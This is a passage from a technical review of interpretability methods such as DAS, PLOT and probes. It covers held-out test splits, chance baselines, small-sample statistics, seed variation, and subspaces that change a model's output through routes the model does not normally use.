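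These arguments are strongest when the score measures what the researcher wants. A probe for front-page headlines is meant to classify new headlines correctly, so a method that uses the labels better performs better at the task. IIA is a less direct measure, because even at equal budgets, a method that uses the labels better may only be better at forcing the output. Running the control task at each label count, with the same pairs, updates and tuning, would show how quickly each method learns to produce arbitrary outputs.

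## Tests on held-out inputs

A method that fits thousands of parameters to a few hundred pairs can score well by exploiting chance features of those pairs. Researchers therefore test the fitted swap on inputs they kept out of training. The strength of this evidence depends on how the test inputs differ from the training inputs. For example, a fit that relies on particular names can still pass a test that reuses those names.

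| What is new in the test | What stays the same | Overfitting that the test can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Base and source pairs | Templates, words, answer format | The fit memorised individual pairs |
| Names or entities | Templates, answer format | The fit learned separately what to do for each word |
| Sentence contexts | Entities, answer format | The fit depends on the wording of the training templates |
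| Output format | The variable and the kind of question | The fit pushes the output towards particular tokens |

Testing on new pairs of inputs is the weakest test, especially if researchers randomly split the pairs instead of the inputs. 400 prompts form 159,600 ordered pairs, so if a random tenth of the pairs is held out, nearly every test prompt also occurs in training. Tests on new sentences from familiar templates can also miss a great deal. No test sentence in *CausalGym* occurs in its training data, yet DAS strongly shifted the odds between the unrelated tokens " dog" and " give".

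Test inputs that differ more from the training inputs have exposed more failures to generalize. A flexible map could no longer align an algorithm with an untrained Pythia when tested on new names, and Boundless DAS likewise failed on an untrained LLaMA when tested on new prompts. In Gemma, learned subspaces for answer position worked only about half the time once the answer labels were digits.

### New entities and new contexts in RAVEL

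*RAVEL* covers five types of entities (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), and Huang and colleagues split the data for each type in two ways. The entity split puts half of the entities in the training set and a quarter each in the development and test sets, with the same prompt templates in all three. The context split divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same. The entity split therefore tests new entities in familiar templates, such as Tokyo when the training set included Paris but not Tokyo, while the context split tests familiar entities in new templates.

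Half of the benchmark's score, called Cause, measures whether a swap changes the target attribute, and the other half, Iso, measures whether it leaves the other attributes alone. For example, if a swap copies the continent from Tokyo into Paris, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

Huang and colleagues report both parts for each entity type. The table shows their averages over the five types, in percent. The multi-task versions of the neuron mask and DAS are also trained for Iso.

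| Method | New entities: Cause | Iso | Overall | New contexts: Cause | Iso | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 53.1 | 25.8 | 39.5 | 53.8 | 24.4 | 39.1 |
| SAE | 29.2 | 67.9 | 48.6 | 32.0 | 61.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe | 38.3 | 59.4 | 48.8 | 45.5 | 56.2 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | 43.3 | 61.0 | 52.2 | 42.5 | 57.1 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | 46.8 | 60.7 | 53.7 | 47.7 | 60.0 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
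| Multi-task DAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 | 48.2 | 83.0 | 65.6 |

DAS has almost the same overall score on the two splits, but it changed the target attribute 64% of the time in new contexts and only 48% of the time for new entities. Tuning may explain part of this gap, because Huang and colleagues choose the number of dimensions on development data, and larger subspaces generally raise Cause and lower Iso. But multi-task DAS also scores 16 points lower on Cause for new entities than in new contexts, and only 5 points higher on Iso.

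The Cause scores of the two neuron masks differ by about one point or less between new contexts and new entities. DAS has a larger gap, especially for a Nobel laureate's country of birth, which it changed correctly in 72.8% of cases in new contexts and 25.3% for new laureates. We would expect this pattern if the extra freedom of DAS lets it fit the training entities individually, although the comparison doesn't prove that explanation.

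Probes show the difference between the splits even more clearly. Linear probes on layer 7 of Llama2-7B were at least 99% accurate in new contexts for every attribute, including laureates' birth years. On new entities, accuracy was 96% for a city's continent, 78% for its country, 18% for its latitude and 1% for a laureate's birth year. A probe can memorise the label of each training entity, which is the kind of memorisation that Hewitt and Liang's control task measures. Testing the same entities in new contexts does not prevent this. Some of the low scores have a simpler cause, which is that the right label may never have occurred in training. For example, nearly every verb has its own past tense, so a new verb usually needs a new label.

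The choice of split can also affect where in the network a variable seems to be. Intervening on the subspaces that multi-task DAS learned for a city's country in the early layers failed to change the country of new cities. The Cause score became relatively high only from layer 8, and the Iso score then rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 by layer 16. A test that reused the training cities could have placed the variable in too early a layer.

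### Public and private test sets in MIB

*MIB*, by Mueller and colleagues, has a training set and a validation set for each task, and two test sets for most tasks, one public and one private. Researchers can try out methods quickly on the public set. They cannot see the private set, and have to submit their fitted maps and token positions to a server for scoring. The private set guards against a slower kind of overfitting, in which researchers try many versions of a method and keep whichever does best on the public set.

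The separation is strictest for indirect object identification. Mueller and colleagues divided the templates, first names, places and objects into four disjoint groups, one for each set. The private test sentences therefore use names, objects and templates that appear nowhere in the public data. This is a harder test than changing only the entities or only the contexts, but it would not show which change caused a failure. The addition questions all use the same six templates, so they do not test new wording in this way.

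| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Colour questions | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ARC, easy questions | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |

These figures count items, and each item can form several pairs with different counterfactual inputs.

### Pairs that should change and pairs that should not

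Many interchange interventions should leave the output as it is, because the base and the source have the same value of the variable or because the prompt asks about something else. If q is the share of such pairs, then

IIA = q × (accuracy on no-change pairs) + (1 - q) × (accuracy on change pairs)

Suppose the output should stay the same in 70% of the test pairs, and the network answers every base input correctly. A method that does nothing is right on those pairs and wrong on the rest, so it scores 70%. A second method makes the right change in 80% of the pairs that need one, but also changes the output in 40% of the pairs that don't. It scores 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% = 66%, so it ranks below the method that does nothing.

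*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses two test sets for each variable. The sensitivity set contains pairs of inputs with different values of the variable, and the invariance set contains pairs with the same value. If every change in the variable should change the output, a method that does nothing scores 0% on sensitivity and 100% on invariance, so its average is 50% regardless of how many pairs each set contains.

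Llama2-7B answers about 95% of *RAVEL*'s prompts correctly without any intervention, so doing nothing would give an Iso score of about 95%, a Cause score near zero, and an overall score of about 48%. On new entities, the SAE and the probe score about the same as this baseline, and PCA scores clearly lower. On new verbs, even multi-task DAS scores close to the baseline, with an Iso score of 90.2%, a Cause score of 8.8%, and an overall score of 49.5%.

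In *MIB*'s version of *RAVEL*, half of the pairs should leave the answer unchanged, so an intervention that does nothing would score about 50%. For a city's country in Llama-3.1, DAS averages 58% over layers and the full-vector swap averages 47%. For addition, half of the pairs are random, and about half of those need no change. The remaining pairs always need one, so doing nothing would score about 25%, not far below the 31% that DAS averages in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues also describe the Gemma results as at chance.

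### PLOT and DAS on the same test sets

PLOT is itself a localization method, which Chang and colleagues designed to avoid a separate DAS fit at every site. It works in four steps:

1. For each variable in the algorithm, record how swapping it should change the output on a set of training pairs.
2. For each candidate site, such as a neuron or a group of principal components, record how swapping it changes the network's output on the same pairs.
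3. Match variables to sites with similar effects, using optimal transport, a technique for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another.
4. On separate calibration pairs, choose how many of the best-matching sites to swap and how strongly.

If all the chosen sites are in one layer, the swap is

h_new = h_base + λ × sum over sites j of w_j P_j (h_source - h_base)

where P_j projects onto site j, the weights w_j come from the matching and add up to 1, and λ is the strength. No step uses gradient descent. PLOT still needs labelled counterfactuals, both to compute the predicted effects and to calibrate the swap.

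Chang and colleagues compared PLOT with DAS on three tasks. The first was the hierarchical equality task. In the second, a small recurrent network added four-bit binary numbers, and the variables were the three internal carries. The third used *MIB*'s colour questions with Gemma-2-2B. They also tested a hybrid method, in which PLOT chose the layer or time step and DAS then learned a subspace there. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over ten seeds for the equality task and five for the others.

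| Test | PLOT | DAS | PLOT, then DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, sensitivity | 99.2 ± 1.7 | 99.4 ± 0.3 | not tested |
| Binary carries, average of sensitivity and invariance | 93.6 ± 2.8 | 99.1 ± 0.7 | 99.1 ± 0.7 |
| Colour questions, answer position | 76.4 ± 11.0 | 92.2 ± 2.8 | 88.1 ± 5.4 |
| Colour questions, answer letter | 95.8 ± 1.2 | 87.0 ± 3.0 | 86.9 ± 5.0 |

For binary addition and the colour questions, the PLOT column shows the version that first selects a layer or time step and then searches its principal components. This version took 68 minutes on the colour questions, compared with 510 for DAS and 25 for the hybrid. On binary addition, the hybrid matched DAS in less than a third of the time. On the equality task, both methods also scored above 99% on invariance, so neither got its high score by leaving the network unchanged.

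DAS was clearly worse than PLOT on the answer letter, which is surprising because DAS is the more expressive method. Copying the whole activation at layer 24, without any fitted subspace, changed the letter correctly on 96.5% to 98.5% of the calibration pairs. DAS had only 200 training pairs and could use at most half of the dimensions. It may have overfitted those pairs, or its optimisation may have stopped before finding a good subspace. Its accuracy on the training pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

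The colour questions have no invariance test. Each variable has 200 test pairs, and a swap should change the variable in all of them. An invariance test for answer position would use pairs that differ only in their option letters. A swap should leave the base's answer unchanged on these pairs, so a subspace that also copies the letter would fail. Chang and colleagues score answers more strictly than *MIB*, because they require the most probable token to be the right letter. They report that *MIB* accepts any continuation that contains the expected letter after a space, so scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

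### A carry that Boundless DAS could not move

The failed carry localization in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* used only pairs for which the swap should have changed one digit of the answer. The two problems in each pair had opposite carries into the tens or hundreds column. For example, the base might be 1342 + 2425 = 3767 and the source 2518 + 1239 = 3757. Both answers end in 7, but only the source carries a one into the tens column, so moving that carry into the base should give 3777. An intervention that left the base's answer unchanged would score 0%, as would one that copied the source's answer.

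The study used 1,024 pairs for training, 256 for tuning and 64 for the final test. It tried four layers and two token positions for each of two Olmo-3-7B checkpoints, one after supervised fine-tuning and one after all post-training. It then compared three seeds on the tuning pairs. The selected subspaces had 2,137 and 2,102 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, just over half.

| Result on the 64 test pairs, percent | After supervised fine-tuning | After all post-training |
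|---|---|---|
| Exact predicted answer | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| Target digit changed as predicted | 1.6 | 14.1 |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5 | 90.3 |

The exact answers amount to 1 and 8 successes. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 0.3% to 8% and 7% to 23%, but even their upper ends are far below the rate a successful localization would produce. In the earlier checkpoint, the swap almost never moved the carry but damaged other digits in more than a third of cases, so the score is not low because the swap was too weak to affect the output.

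The tuning scores were similarly low, but the tuning pairs were used only to choose among fits, so their scores don't show how well the subspaces fit the training pairs. A high training score would point to overfitting.

### Small samples

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent items is

standard error = √(p(1 - p)/n)

With 50 test items and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/50) = 0.042, or about 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. With the 1,188 items in the ARC test set, the standard error would be 0.9 points.

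To compare two methods on the same items, we can count the items that only one of them gets right. Suppose that, out of 50 items, only the first method is right on six and only the second is right on two. The first method leads by 8 percentage points. If the methods were equally good, the standard error of this difference would be √8/50, or 5.7 points, so the lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

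Counting pairs instead of items can make the results look more precise than they are. The binary addition test of Chang and colleagues has 1,664 pairs, but these come from only 64 base inputs with 26 sources each. If results for the same base input have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average increases by a factor of

1 + (26 - 1)ρ

A correlation of 0.1 gives a factor of 3.5, so the test is about as informative as one with 475 independent pairs. Researchers can account for this by resampling whole problems instead of pairs when they compute confidence intervals, as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* does for several of its experiments.

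### Choosing the best layer on the test data

Suppose a method has a true accuracy of 80% at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, and a researcher tests every layer on the same 50 items. If errors at different layers were independent, the best layer would score about 90% on average. Because nearby layers tend to fail on the same items, the inflation is probably smaller, but it still favours methods with more layers, positions or settings to choose from.

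The post-training study also shows why a second test set matters. Besides Boundless DAS, the study tested copying whole activations over short stretches of text. It ranked 93 combinations of layer and length on 16 problems, then tested the top-ranked one on 64 new problems. There, copying the activations had almost no average effect on the log odds of the predicted digit (-0.006 and -0.016 in the two checkpoints) and never produced the complete predicted answer.

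Chang and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing the layer, the number of dimensions and the other settings on calibration pairs, and using the test pairs only for the final score. The averages over layers in *MIB* remove the bias from choosing a layer, but not from choosing the best token position within each layer. If both choices used the test items, the best-layer scores on the colour questions would be the most inflated, because that test set is the smallest.

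Huang and colleagues say in the main text of *RAVEL* that they took the highest test score over all layers. In the appendix, they say they tuned on development data and used layer 16 for cities and layer 7 for everything else. The difference probably matters little for the overall ranking, since the test sets contain between 4,000 and 33,000 pairs. But the 4,000 pairs for new physical objects come from only about 100 objects, so the result for those objects is less precise than it would be with 4,000 independent pairs.

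### Variation across seeds

These standard errors describe only the uncertainty from the choice of test items. Fitting the method with a different seed can give a different subspace and score. The version of PLOT that searches the original neurons in all layers at once averaged 42.9% on answer position, with a standard deviation of 33.8 points over five seeds, so a single run could have made it look useless or fairly good.

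Variation between seeds also makes it hard to rank the better methods. Averaged over both variables in the colour questions, DAS scored 89.6% and PLOT 86.1%, with standard deviations of 2.1 and 5.3 points. Dividing each by √5 gives standard errors of about 0.9 and 2.4 points. DAS's lead of 3.5 points is about 1.4 times its standard error, which is too small to establish which method is better overall. Huang and colleagues report a single run for each method, so the smaller gaps in their table are even harder to interpret.

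The selected location can change with the seed. When Chang and colleagues used PLOT to find the layer for answer position, it selected layer 17 with three seeds and layer 19 with the other two.

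## Subspaces that change the output by a route the model does not use

A fitted swap can work on every new input and still misdescribe the network, because it may change the output through a route the network never uses when it runs normally. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and give an example small enough to check by hand.

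### A swap that works for every input

Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is 2 × 0 + x = x. The first value has no influence on the output and the second is always 0, so x reaches the output only through the third. Copying the third value from a run on a source input x' into a run on a base input x changes the output to x', as it should.

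Swapping along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same result. The source and base activations differ by (x' - x) × (1, 0, 1), and the component of this difference along v is (x' - x)/√2. The swap therefore adds (x' - x)/2 to each of the first two values:

h_new = ((x + x')/2, (x' - x)/2, x)

output = 2 × (x' - x)/2 + x = x'

With x = 1 and x' = 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output equals x' for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100% on any test set, even though v does not include the third value.

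The direction v combines the directions of two hidden values. The first value tracks x but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction causally disconnected. The second value affects the output but is 0 for every input, so they call its direction dormant. Swapping either value alone therefore leaves the output unchanged. Swapping along the diagonal v, however, adds half of the difference in the first value to the second.

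Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula for the effect of a swap describes the same mechanism, and Sutter and colleagues' maps use it with an extra matrix. The toy case requires only ordinary one-dimensional DAS, unlike the theorem on unrestricted maps.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2

A transformer's MLP layers expand each token's activation into a longer hidden vector, then shrink it with a weight matrix. In GPT-2 Small, the hidden vector has 3,072 entries and the layer's output has 768, so the hidden vector has at least 2,304 independent disconnected directions, along which changes do not affect the layer's output.

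Makelov and colleagues looked for where the model represents the order of the names in sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information and heads in layers 9 to 11 read it. The MLP in layer 8 is between them but seemed to contribute little.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to fit one direction in the hidden vector of that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, which is the sum of all layers' outputs up to that point. The test sentences used a new template and new names, objects and places. The table shows how much each swap reduced the log odds of the right name over the wrong one, as a percentage of the original log odds, and how often it changed the answer. A reduction above 100% means that the average log odds favor the wrong name, which is the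 aim of the swap.

| What the swap copies | MLP: reduction in log odds | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: reduction in log odds | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Fitted direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Ignored part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole activation | -8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

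The second row is the main check they propose. It removes the component of the fitted direction that downstream weights ignore and swaps along what remains. If the network really uses the direction, this should make little difference. The MLP direction lost most of its effect, and the residual-stream direction lost little. (No direction in the residual stream is ignored by every later component, so there they counted a direction as ignored if three of the heads that use the name order do not read it.)

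In the MLP, the ignored part of the direction separated the two name orders much better than the part that affects the output, as in the toy network. The MLP's own output also barely reflected the name order in normal runs but depended on it strongly after the swap.

Using more dimensions did not help. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the log odds by 62%, but by only 17% when the ignored and effective parts of the subspace's directions were copied separately.

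The strongest evidence comes from an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs had a normal size. Makelov and colleagues fitted DAS to the hidden vector of this random layer and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The effect was even larger than with the trained MLP. A direction of this kind therefore doesn't depend on anything layer 8 has learned, only on the layer receiving the name order and being able to write to where later heads read it. For this reason, they expect similar directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components.

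### Factual recall

The second experiment used GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, DAS fitted a direction in an MLP to make the model give one subject the other's answer, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Swapping activations along these directions often succeeded across many layers, but removing the ignored part of the direction eliminated the effect, and copying the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the ignored part and about 0.4 with the rest of the direction.

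Makelov and colleagues also prove that, for any such swap, a small edit to the layer's output weights has the same effect on that layer's output for the prompt. This helps explain why earlier researchers could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it. A successful edit is still useful for changing the model's answer, but it does not show where the model stores the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

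Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that these cases are illusions. They first apply the main check to the real route in the toy network, (0, 0, 1). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so only the component of (0, 0, 1) along that direction affects the output, and that component is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this shorter vector in the swap formula keeps only 20% of the effect. With x = 1 and x' = 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the route that Makelov and colleagues call genuine.

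The same calculation for (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40%, so in the toy network the check keeps less of the real route than of the spurious one. These percentages depend on the length of the shortened vector. Swapping along the subspace it spans requires rescaling it to a unit vector, and both directions then become (0, 2, 1)/√5 and keep 100%. With or without this rescaling, the check cannot tell which route is spurious in this network. The toy network is an extreme case because its output depends on only one direction, whereas the output of GPT-2's MLP depends on up to 768.

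Their deeper objection is that the toy network has no single correct description. In rotated coordinates, its output can be written as

x - x + x

where the first term comes from the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the second from (-1, 1, 0)/√2, and the third from the third hidden value. Replacing either the first or the third x with x' gives x'. On this view, (1, 1, 0)/√2 does carry x, and another direction normally cancels its contribution.

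Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets about 91.6% right, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the log odds can halve without changing behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. When they repeated the experiment, they too found an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. For factual recall, they object that each direction was fitted to and tested on a single pair of facts, so it probably overfitted.

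Makelov and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their original paper already addresses two of these points. They defend the log odds by arguing that several components usually share a task, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself. They also accept that the MLP could contain two subspaces that cancel, but consider this unlikely. The subspaces would have to cancel almost exactly in many layers, and the random MLP had a working direction even though training had given it no role. A rotation that made the spurious direction look natural would also have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which seem to do different jobs.

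The published version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), adds Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as an author. This version says that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Overfitting plausibly explains the factual recall results, but it is a weaker explanation for the name-order results, which come from new names and a new template. The reply does not address the random MLP.

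It is fair to object that the name-order example has low IIA, so nobody relying on IIA would have located the variable in that MLP. But a benchmark that scores by log odds, as *CausalGym* does, would give the direction a substantial score.

### Activations outside their normal range

The toy swap produces the hidden values (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. Such abnormal activations are not enough to identify a spurious route, because ordinary swaps produce them too. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a simple example in which all normal activations lie within a circle of radius r. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is √2 × r from the centre. The paper also reports abnormal activations after swaps along a mean difference, after SAE reconstructions and after Boundless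 DAS.

The paper distinguishes harmless departures, which do not affect later layers, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. Which pathway a subspace uses matters if the claim is that the network stores a variable there, but it need not matter if the claim is only that the subspace can control the output.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, tries to automate the distinction. It flags an activation that is far from the usual distribution and labels it pernicious if the swap also has at least 10% of the original effect. This rule would wrongly label many correct localizations as pernicious, because swapping a variable that the network uses should have a large effect.

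Distance from normal activations is no better on its own in the toy network, where those activations lie on the line (x, 0, x). Swapping the real route gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.83 from the line, while the spurious swap gives (3, 2, 1), which is closer, at 2.45.

### Hidden pathways planted in language models

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found the same pattern in larger models. They added pathways to GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways stay inactive on every prompt in the experiment unless an intervention pushes later activity beyond its normal range. Switching the pathways off shows which successful swaps depended on them.

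The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she". DAS was tested when it was free to use planted pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range. On the pronoun task, these pathways supplied more than half of the preference for the predicted answer in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on held-out pairs. On agreement, that share of successes ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen suggest that DAS relies less on the pathways when the natural signal is strong.

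The fits were in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as a safer site than an MLP. The planted pathways show that fits there can still find subspaces that change the output by a route the model does not use, if such routes exist. They don't show how often training creates these routes.

On the pronoun task, two measures of distance from normal activations identified the spurious successes worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. Liu and Chen therefore propose a test of the later layers:

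1. Record the normal range of each later MLP neuron on inputs with the same answer.
2. Repeat the swap, but force these neurons to stay within their ranges.
3. Measure how much of the preference for the predicted answer disappears.

This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways drove individual neurons out of range. On the three larger models, the AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.70 when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal. A version that compares whole patterns of activity with similar normal runs improved most of these results, but remained near chance on the pronoun task in GPT-2 and Qwen.

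In GPT-2, adding a penalty for abnormal later activity to the DAS objective reduced the share of successes on the pronoun task that used the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The overall success rate fell only from 94-98% to 87-89%. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the subspace that really carried gender, at least 92% of its remaining successes still used the planted pathways.

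In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The exception was a version of DAS in Qwen that could not use the main direction, where about 30% of successes on agreement depended heavily on them. These figures are only partly reassuring, because the threshold for heavy dependence caught 80% to 94% of planted out-of-range cases but at most 2.6% of planted in-range cases.

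### Several algorithms in one network

Even a swap that changes the output through routes the model normally uses may not identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then tested groups of neurons as locations for the variables of two candidate algorithms. Each algorithm reached an IIA of 100% at several locations.

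Méloux and colleagues searched through groups of neurons exhaustively, so neither a learned rotation nor gradient descent can explain the result. Such a search is possible only in tiny networks, and it does not show how many explanations would fit a language model. They suggest that researchers could either accept any explanation that predicts or controls behaviour, or demand stricter criteria and several kinds of evidence.

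### Which controls could detect a spurious route

| Control | Could it detect the failure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs | Usually not | The toy swap is exact for every input. New facts could still expose a direction that fits only one pair. |
| Fewer dimensions or a linear map | No | A single direction is enough. |
| Matched supervision | No | Equal labels and tuning do not restrict the route. |
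| Random subspaces | No | A random direction rarely combines the two ingredients, so the fitted one scores far higher. |
| Arbitrary output words | Only as a warning | The two ingredients can produce unrelated words, but so can a site that carries the variable. |
| Fully untrained network | Rarely | Its later layers have not learned to turn the signal into an answer. |
| Random weights in one layer | Yes, for a claim about that layer | If the effect survives, it does not depend on what the layer learned. |
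| Whole-activation swap | Sometimes | It has no effect if the real route bypasses the site, but in the toy network it also gives x'. |
| Removing the ignored part | Sometimes | It exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2 but cannot separate the two routes in the toy network. |
| Keeping later neurons in range | Sometimes | It misses abnormal combinations of normal values. |

Difference-in-means is another comparison that takes little compute. A dormant direction has nearly the same value for both classes, so the difference between their averages contains almost none of it. If DAS has a large effect at a site where difference-in-means and the whole-activation swap have none, it has probably found a spurious route. In GPT-2's layer 8, comparing DAS with the whole-activation swap alone would have been reason to suspect such a route in the MLP, where the whole-activation swap increased the log odds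 of the right name by 8% while the DAS swap reduced them by 46.7%. The same comparison would have given no reason to suspect one in the residual stream, where both swaps greatly reduced the log odds.
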